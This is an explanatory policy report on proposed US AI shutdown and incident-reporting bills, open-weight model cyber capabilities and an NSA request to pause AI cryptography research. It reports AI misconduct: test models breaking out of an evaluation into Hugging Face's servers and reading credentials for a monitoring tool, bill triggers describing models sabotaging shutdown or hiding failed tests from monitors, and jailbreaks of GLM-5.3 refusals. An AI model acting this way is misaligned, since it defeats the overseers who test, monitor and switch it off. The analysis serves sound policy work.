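Most of the drafting was done before OpenAI disclosed the incident, although Congress appeared to respond within 48 hours. A copy of the Kill Switch Act on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft Obernolte and Trahan published in June, and Moran's separate bill on incident reporting dates from 23 June. The incident gave the sponsors an audience and a reason to hurry, but it had much less influence on what they wrote, which helps explain why the best-known bill fits the incident badly.

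### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to keep the technical means to stop a model and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to stop one. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, would write the rules within 90 days of enactment and update them every year.

A system falls under the bill if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others and, with its affiliates, have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. If the department counted each model separately, this revenue condition would exempt the newest and most capable models. Fable 5, for example, came out in June 2026, so it earned nothing in 2025. The department could avoid this by treating all Claude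 models as one system, or by using its power under the bill to change the definition.

The secretary could issue an order after determining that one of four things has happened outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, which killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
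- It concealed an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The second condition sets a high bar, but the last two could set a very low one. A programming agent that hides a failed test from the software checking its work has concealed an action from a monitor, and arguably pursued a goal nobody intended. The order would still have to be proportionate to the incident. It could suspend a single account or pattern of use, cut off all users, or shut the system down.

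Before acting, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but does not need their agreement. Once the secretary issues an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and activity records, and tell users how the order affects them as far as practicable. It has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in effect in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill has no rule on whether that court may pause the order, so the ordinary rules on stays would presumably apply.

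A company that defies an order could pay up to $20 million a day. For a developer that only just meets the revenue condition, 25 days of defiance at that rate would cost a year's revenue from the system. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not cover the event that made it famous. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the environment once the models were on Hugging Face's servers. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it, and OpenAI never offered the prototype to anyone outside the company.

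### Reports before orders

Moran's bill would give the government information but no power to shut anything down. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), H.R. 9477, the Commerce Department would decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have seven days to report certain events, including a model trying to evade oversight, theft of its weights, and the discovery that it could seriously help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders. Failure to report could cost developers up to $2 million a day.

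The bill treats tests more carefully than the Kill Switch Act does. A developer need not report evasive behaviour that appeared only because an evaluation was designed to produce it, as long as customers are not using the model and the behaviour does not indicate how it would act if they were. OpenAI probably could not have relied on that exemption in July, because its evaluation was designed to measure attacks on test targets and the models attacked a real company. OpenAI was also selling, or about to sell, one of those models.

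Developers would also have to report near misses, in which only luck or someone outside the company prevented serious harm. It would have been a near miss, for example, if Hugging Face's security team had stopped the intruders before they got in. Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach. If the bill had been in force and those signs had met its definitions, the government might have heard about the problem in time to ask questions.

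To encourage honesty, the bill would keep reports secret and stop governments from using them to regulate or punish the developer. Agencies could still use them to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. That exception is broad enough for a report to justify a shutdown order, and developers would consider this when deciding how much to disclose.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, combines reporting, audits and an emergency power. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a strong enforcement power attached. The bill applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and larger companies have more duties. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would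 have to hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, and could also do so without a referral. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the bill covers a developer's internal use, so it would have applied to OpenAI's prototype. It would also require developers to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, with no exemption for tests.

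| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | An incident that has already happened | A present or impending catastrophic risk |
| Models used only inside the company | Apparently not covered | Covered |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order; 90 days, renewable, for a final one |
| Duty to publish the order | None | Final orders only, with redactions |
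| Court review | Petition within 60 days | Final orders only, except for constitutional claims |
| Highest penalty for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison |

A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination of risk. The secretary must normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but can skip this step if the danger is too imminent to wait. The developer then has ten days to apply for a hearing, and the same secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide the case. At the hearing, the government must show the developer everything it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.

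### What the bills would have changed in June

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have allowed the order against Anthropic. Amazon bypassed Fable's safeguards during stress-testing, which the bill exempts, and nobody had reported ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The suspicion about a South Korean company's access to Mythos concerned a customer's identity, which is not one of the four triggers. A government that believed a catastrophe was coming would have had to wait for a qualifying incident. If one had happened, the secretary could have acted within hours and chosen a narrow measure, such as suspending one customer. But officials would only have had to report to Congress, with no deadline, and would never have had to publish their evidence.

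The FRONTIER Act would have been fast enough, because a provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Officials would have had to claim that Fable presented an impending risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, and a bypass that exposed a few minor, known flaws is weak evidence for that. But they could have made the claim provisionally, before any technical assessment existed.

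Anthropic's best argument in June was that other public models gave the same help. The bill is unclear about how much that would count. It defines the relevant danger as assistance "that is not publicly available", which seems to exclude anything a user could get from GPT-5.5. But a separate exemption for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model of this kind. A secretary could cite that condition to argue that a rival chatbot's answers don't count. Congress ought to clarify this in the bill.

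The bill would have helped most with the form of the order. The secretary could have restricted Fable only for particular people, purposes or channels, or only until a specified safeguard was in place, and let the vetted organisations that used Mythos for defence keep it. The order would also have had to describe in writing the dangerous circumstances, the conditions for lifting it and any repair that would be enough. The bill sets no minimum notice, so officials could still have given Anthropic only 90 minutes.

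But its protections would have come too late. The June order lasted 18 days, and a provisional order can last 45. The public would never have had a right to see such an order, and courts could have reviewed it only through a constitutional challenge to the law itself. Even if Anthropic had applied for a hearing on the first day, the answer could have taken until 12 July. If it had also applied that day to have the order lifted, the secretary would have had 14 days to reply, until 26 June, the day Lutnick restored Mythos to approved American organisations without any such law.

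The Center for American Progress has called for time limits, disclosure and court review of any such power. The FRONTIER Act puts a time limit on every order but provides for disclosure and court review only of final orders, which a government can avoid issuing by settling with the company first. Congress could close that gap without slowing officials' initial response by requiring the secretary to publish a redacted provisional order within a week and letting a court review it while it is in force.

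In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for a lawful power to block models, though his company had the most reason to resent one. A developer can accept such a power in principle and still object to the grounds on which officials used export controls.

A graduated scheme would give officials options between writing a letter and shutting a model down. The Kill Switch Act lists possible steps, including slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, suspending it and moving users to an earlier version, but it would require CISA only to consider imposing them. In June, officials might have had all of Fable's security-related requests sent to an older model while the two sides studied Amazon's report. Defenders would have lost some capability, but people writing ordinary software would have noticed little. Combined with Moran's reports, such steps would let officials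 respond to early signs of trouble with limited measures. This would work only if officials were willing to use those measures, and an official who fears blame may think that slowing a model looks too weak after an attack.

Neither bill requires the secretary to consult allied governments, or to restore access to foreign defenders when American ones get theirs back.

### Objections to a shutdown power

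Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warned that the Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". That overstates the power, because an order requires an incident and a court can eventually review it. But the vague triggers, the lack of an expiry date and the secretary's role in judging the company's first appeal would help an administration that wanted to punish a developer. Judge Lin found in August that this administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic in the Pentagon dispute. The FRONTIER Act would give its power to the Secretary of Commerce, the position held by the official who signed the June letter. The secretary would have to consult a new under secretary for AI security, but would appoint that person and could overrule them.

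A clear legal power could also strengthen informal requests. Officials can now threaten to use export controls, but using them against a hosted model may be illegal. A shutdown statute would give officials a threat they could legally carry out, and they could still avoid blame by making an informal request first. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by making its own procedure the only way for any federal official to limit a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Action outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But informal requests are already unenforceable, and companies that are afraid to ask the White House a question are unlikely to sue it. The government might also avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, which his lawyers could call a separate ground.

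A shutdown mechanism gives attackers another target. Someone who took control of it, or forged a convincing order, could cut off a model for every hospital and bank that relied on it. For hosted models, the added risk is limited because developers already have shutdown controls, as Anthropic showed in June. The reports would be a newer target, since they would collect descriptions of dangerous abilities and failed safeguards in one government system.

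Delay is another problem, because the FRONTIER Act and the reporting bill both allow 180 days for their main rules. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than double in that time. CISA, already short of staff, would have only 90 days under the Kill Switch Act.

The July incident provides little evidence that the government needs a shutdown power. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion, and OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off its researchers' access. Neither company needed an order to act. Earlier reporting and stronger containment would have helped more than a shutdown power. In June, Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable when officials asked, which is better evidence for a binding power, but the danger in that case was much less clear. The power would be justified if a developer refused to act on a serious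 danger, which did not happen in either month.

### The argument against waiting for that case

Supporters of a statute can answer that by the time such a case arrives, it may be too late to create the power. Lieu warns that AI systems may resist human intervention, and a model that can hide from its monitors or copy itself elsewhere might be hard to switch off. The July models gave some support to this when they accessed credentials for OpenAI's monitoring tool. Reading credentials is much less serious than disabling the monitoring, and OpenAI believes the models were focused on solving the test. But a more capable model with a longer task might have a reason to use them. Developers can build and practise a reliable way to stop their models while the models still obey it, and it would be reckless to delay.

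The other part is economic, because withdrawing a model costs more as more organisations build it into their work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a restriction would prevent $100 million in expected losses a year and would cost $50 million today, but that the cost doubles every year as dependence grows. Next year the restriction would only break even. The year after, it would cost $200 million, and a government that weighed the costs and benefits correctly would leave the model running even though it was as dangerous as before. Officials who fear blame might give up on restricting it sooner, because they would have to answer for every hospital that lost access.

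This is a good argument for preparing early, which is different from restricting models early. The disruption a shutdown would cause grows more slowly if users have a fallback, so the Kill Switch Act's provision for moving to a backup or an earlier version would help more than the power to impose fines. A government could also require developers and their largest customers to hold a yearly drill in switching to an older model, which would show roughly how much disruption a real order would cause.

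Waiting has some value too, because a law passed in a hurry could fix the wrong definitions in place. The drafters wrote the Kill Switch Act before the July incident, and the bill may not cover it. At an event on 1 December, Lieu said Congress should set broad standards and let agencies work out the details, because specific requirements could need revisiting as the technology changes (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). That would partly address the problem by keeping the law up to date, but it would also give more discretion to the officials whom critics don't trust.

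### The bills in December 2026

At the end of November, the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, four months after its introduction. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after the House referred it to two committees on 23 July. The new Congress convenes on 3 January. Any of the three bills that Congress has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

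Their prospects may be better then. House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus in November, and he expects a Democratic majority to hold more hearings and votes on AI. He told the industry and the administration to expect regulation, and he plans to publish a broader bill on safety testing and disclosure before the end of the year.

The main obstacle to the FRONTIER Act is its limits on state law, which have little to do with emergency orders. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which would affect laws in California, New York and Illinois. Lieu rejects any bill that limits what states can do. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one, but she had not yet published the text of a bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.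 The simpler Kill Switch Act can move forward without settling this dispute, but the FRONTIER Act has the more careful emergency procedure.

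## Open-weight models that no government can recall

The House bills on emergency shutdowns assume that a developer can switch off its model. A developer that has published the weights can't, so a shutdown order would achieve very little.

### What an order can reach

A government could make the developer and platforms such as Hugging Face take down an open-weight model's files, which would stop some new downloads. But people who already had the files could keep using and sharing them, and the files could stay available on servers abroad.

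An order to improve the safeguards would not affect those copies either. Baptista and Chen report that in August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced screening and monitoring for its GLM-5.3 model. These safeguards work only where Z.ai controls access.

Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 2,800 gigabytes of memory at one byte each. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fit on one large AI server. People without such machines can rent access from a hosting company, and a government can order a host in its own territory to stop serving a model. That would inconvenience many ordinary users, but an attacker with a server or a stolen cloud account could keep running the model.

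### The July assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI published their test results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model turned out to be well behind the best closed models. If it had been closer to them, neither government would have had any obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

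ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack in stages, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for Z.ai's older GLM-5.2, but it never reached the final stage, which the best closed models reached in 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

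On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it in six and seven. Kimi K3's one success is enough to show that it can take over a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access.

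The institutes called these results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contained a planted route.

The test scores also overstate the gap for an attacker. The institutes switched off the closed models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3 attempted the attacks with its own safeguards in place. A criminal therefore has to choose between a weaker model that attempts the attack and a stronger one that may refuse and whose developer may close the account.

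### Later models

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It trained the model to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

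Anthropic's researchers thought that GLM-5.3 had ended the head start Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the model can build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its refusals 64 to 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product, but CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In early June, Anthropic had predicted that rivals would need six to twelve months to catch up, but by its own account the first open-weight rival took less than three.

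A later experiment used the model to attack flaws that defenders had already fixed. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the updated Firefox reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and built attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Once a user loaded a web page, the attacker could read their files and steal saved passwords. If AI helps defenders publish more fixes, it also gives attackers more to work from, so shipping updates faster may matter as much as finding flaws.

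The strongest result so far came in December, when AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's latest model, whose weights came out on 4 November, with one of the two models that the US government restricted in June. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos never did. These differences could easily be chance with so few attempts, so the results support a tie. Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. Neither model solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. The networks again had no human defenders.

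*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot says it measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Yet the model did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, and AISI did not need to modify it. The reduction may have been small, or it may matter less on a network range, where a model can sometimes make progress without writing a new exploit.

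### How far behind open models are

Researchers measure an open model's lag by counting the days since a closed model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) did this with an index of general ability in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out, but by this method the lag grows daily until somebody publishes a better open model.

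Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models an average of four months behind the frontier in general capability for the first part of 2026. The lag in cybersecurity is longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* based its estimate on several tests of GLM-5.3. That model had beaten Fable 5 on CyberGym, so a single test is a poor basis for judging the lag.

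*How far behind are open models?* finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be more accurate, because developers can train on public test questions, even by accident. Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Governments that test unreleased models may therefore have more warning than the public dates suggest.

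Restrictions on closed models might lengthen the lag. Developers can improve a model through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that filters on closed models may have kept Moonshot from copying those models' hacking skills this way. That might explain Kimi K3's weak results in July. But Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on practice tasks, which doesn't require answers from another developer's model, so filters can probably delay open models only for a while.

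### What the lag is worth

Restricting a closed model can hinder attackers only until an equally good open model appears, because they can then switch to it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse of a closed model would cause $100 million of expected harm a year. A restriction removes 60 per cent of that risk until an open model catches up, and nothing afterwards, so it prevents $5 million of expected harm for each month it is effective. If the open model takes six months to catch up, the restriction prevents at most $30 million of harm, however long officials keep it in force, and if it takes three months, the limit falls to $15 million.

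Suppose a restriction costs $50 million a year and brings a $30 million benefit, all of it in the first six months, before someone publishes a comparable open model. Keeping the restriction for those six months costs $25 million and is just worthwhile. Keeping it for a full year costs $50 million for the same benefit. Officials should therefore reconsider such an order whenever a comparable open model comes out.

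The real limit may be lower, because weaker open models are already good enough for easier attacks. But this calculation leaves out what defenders can do during the lag. If they fix a flaw before the open model arrives, users who install the update are already protected from it. AISI therefore treats the lag as time to prepare, which is an argument for giving defenders a closed model before the public gets it.

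Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, 148 days before Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro. The June order cut off approved American defenders' access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, about a tenth of those 148 days, and foreign defenders' access for longer. The NCSC expects that in 2027 open-weight models will gain the abilities of today's best closed models, including the two that solved Zero Energy.

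### The market after the June order

Z.ai offered an alternative to Fable almost immediately after the order. Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release of GLM-5.2 to 13 June, the next day, while CAISI dates the release of the model's weights to 16 June. Both dates could be right if customers could use a hosted version before Z.ai released the weights.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 rivalled Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent and cost about half as much to run. AISI found that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6, on security tasks that both models solved every time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, cost 28 cents on tasks for which Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

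By August, companies were using open models on a large scale. Fireworks, which runs them for other businesses, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day, according to SemiAnalysis. That was twice the volume that OpenAI's service for software developers handled in late March.

These numbers don't show that the order drove customers away from closed models. They compare two companies in different months, and they don't include Fireworks' volume just before 12 June. SemiAnalysis emphasizes capability and price, which would have attracted customers anyway. Fable had also been on sale for only three days, so few companies can have moved their work off it.

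American alternatives also improved during the shutdown. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, and that the model beat Mythos 5 on key tests. The article also quotes Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI and doubts that China has the chips or data to build a competitive frontier model.

Weekly figures for each customer from the hosting companies could settle whether the order pushed businesses toward open models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers could all switch to GLM-5.2 in June, but only Anthropic's had just lost a model. If Anthropic's customers moved to open models faster than OpenAI's did, the order probably caused part of the shift. Without that comparison, there is only weak evidence that the order changed what companies bought, though there is good evidence that it gave Z.ai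 a marketing opportunity. Allied governments, which were already looking for fallbacks, may have responded more strongly than businesses.

### Limits on who may use Chinese models

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, a programming tool, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and perform well. They called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

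The chairmen want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. The ban would be enforceable because contractors who violated it could lose their contracts. It could also reduce dependence on Chinese developers. It would do almost nothing to stop misuse, because criminal gangs are not federal contractors. If the ban covered security teams at power companies and hospitals, it would also take useful tools from some defenders.

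Supporting American open models would reduce that loss by giving those teams a substitute. In early December, Ergo was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the remaining loss would be noticeable but not crippling. However, Washington can't recall an American model's weights either, and the better the model becomes at security work, the more it adds to the capabilities attackers can download.

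The Trump administration's voluntary framework offers a 30-day government review only for closed models, which their developers could still withdraw after release. Open-weight models are exempt, even though nobody can withdraw them. The exemption mattered less when open models were far behind, but AISI's comparison with Mythos 5 makes it hard to justify.

### The case for publishing weights

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions on access to Mythos. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools that aren't controlled by a few closed-model companies. This argument is somewhat persuasive because Project Glasswing had admitted about 200 organisations, although Z.ai also has a commercial interest in making it.

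Open models also help defenders keep data private. A hospital investigating a break-in, for example, can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to an outside company. Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's test models broke into in July, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Researchers need open weights for work they can't do through a company's service, such as examining a model's internal workings. AISI's Model Transparency team relies on them for some of its safety research. An outright ban would therefore hurt one of the institutions that governments depend on to judge the danger.

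The safety organisation SaferAI argues against publishing models with dangerous abilities. In its tests, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks that could serve either research or weapons. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about highly cyber-capable open models three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. His warning may be right even though OpenAI would benefit if its competitors stopped giving models away.

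The harm so far is difficult to measure. Lambert (2026) reconsidered his position in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, written in October after a rush of critical flaws that some called "Black October". He saw the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, and he did not treat a large cryptocurrency theft as strong evidence of new harm, because that industry has always had many thefts. The NCSC's November warning about attackers using cheap open models is more direct evidence, though it doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without the models.

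The case for open weights is strongest when a model is no better at attacks than models already available, because publishing it adds little risk. The first open model to reach a new level of ability is the hardest to justify releasing, because defenders have no more time to prepare once it is out.

### Limits on publication

A restriction on an open-weight model has to come before publication, so China's government is best placed to restrict the leading open models. It already requires developers to file AI services offered to the public in China, but that filing does not by itself stop people abroad from downloading the weights.

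Beijing might act if someone used a Chinese open model against Chinese companies. But Chinese developers win customers abroad with open models, and limiting publication would send some of those customers back to American companies.

Z.ai and Moonshot chose their own precautions in 2026. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested safeguards and gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. This arrangement resembled Glasswing but had an end date. Two weeks is enough for a well-staffed company to fix its most urgent flaws, but many volunteer maintainers need longer.

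A developer that held its weights back for 90 days, as long as Anthropic normally waits before publishing details of a flaw, would give defenders much more time. But it would risk losing its customers to a rival that published sooner, since the best open model is only about three months behind the closed frontier. Few companies would accept that risk alone, so a delay that long would probably require a government to make all its leading developers wait. Both Beijing and Washington would have to impose the delay to cover the leading open models of December 2026.

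## The request to pause AI research on cryptography

A government can restrict an open-weight model only before its developer publishes it. In late 2026 the US government reportedly tried to act even earlier, by asking developers to stop making certain discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private and verifies who sent a message or software update.

Cryptography depends on problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a huge number into its prime factors, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem. A large quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has published "post-quantum" standards based on other mathematical problems, and organisations are slowly adopting them. A second danger is that an AI model might find a shortcut that works on ordinary computers.

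### The reported request and the companies' answer

On 3 December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. The NSA also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency, according to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

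VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports that the administration asked for a pause, and that it is unclear whether every company agreed. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

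The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). An agency could ask for a pause in one line of research without slowing AI in general, so this denial doesn't rule out the request. But the public evidence for the request still comes from unnamed sources.

The companies confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. They were also adding safeguards to commercial and internal models to stop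 them from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They did not announce a pause or mention an NSA request.

The companies' actions were closer to a pause than their written statements were. The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography. Faisal dates this to mid-November, which is consistent with Chen responding to the reported request, though he may have acted on his own fears. AsiaOne's *Anthropic restricts Claude's cryptography work as concerns mount over AI's rapid development* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 8 December that it was restricting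 the use of Claude to prevent it from breaking cryptography. If those limits apply to customers, they could also stop academic cryptographers, whom the reported request did not cover.

### HAWK, a weakness found in time

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who signed a document or piece of software. It was a candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards and had survived two years of expert review, but nobody had deployed it. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. The model, working with one researcher, needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage to find it.

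The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. Halving a strength of 128 bits therefore cuts the work from 2<sup>128</sup> steps to 2<sup>64</sup>, a reduction by a factor of about 18 billion billion.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to the website PostQuantum.com. They lost years of work, but no bank or hospital had to change anything. If the attack had appeared after phone and car makers adopted HAWK, criminals might have been able to forge software updates while manufacturers looked for a replacement.

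Review is supposed to eliminate weak candidates, and people did this before AI. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke another candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer.

Outsiders can also quickly check an attack like the one on HAWK. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Anthropic's other July result, a better attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, is harder to verify. A computer-checked proof helps, but experts still have to confirm that the theorem states the right claim.

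In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green said the timing was excellent because organisations are choosing new methods now and can still drop a bad one. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines all of the hard problems at once.

### Weaknesses in systems already in use

The weaknesses that the companies confirmed in December are more dangerous than HAWK's because people already rely on the affected cryptography. A software maker can often fix an ordinary flaw with one update, but a weakness in the mathematics requires every affected program and device to switch to a different method, which both ends of a connection have to support.

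That takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. An executive order that President Trump signed in June gives federal agencies until 2035, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

Some of the damage would also reach into the past. In an advisory quoted by Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple rule for this problem. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old encryption, and z the years until an attacker can break it. The data is in danger if

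x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, the hospital needs four years to switch to new encryption, and attackers will be able to break its current encryption in eight years. A record sent just before the switch should stay secret until year 14, but an attacker who copied it could read it in year 8. Publishing a working attack today would reduce the eight years to almost nothing, and the hospital would still need four years to switch.

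Even a warning can help attackers. After the NSA's advisory of 2 December, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred, partly from the methods that the agency told operators to remove, that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. But Matishak and Martin point out that none of those methods was approved for national security systems anyway, which weakens his inference. According to Faisal, the Financial Times reported that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites.

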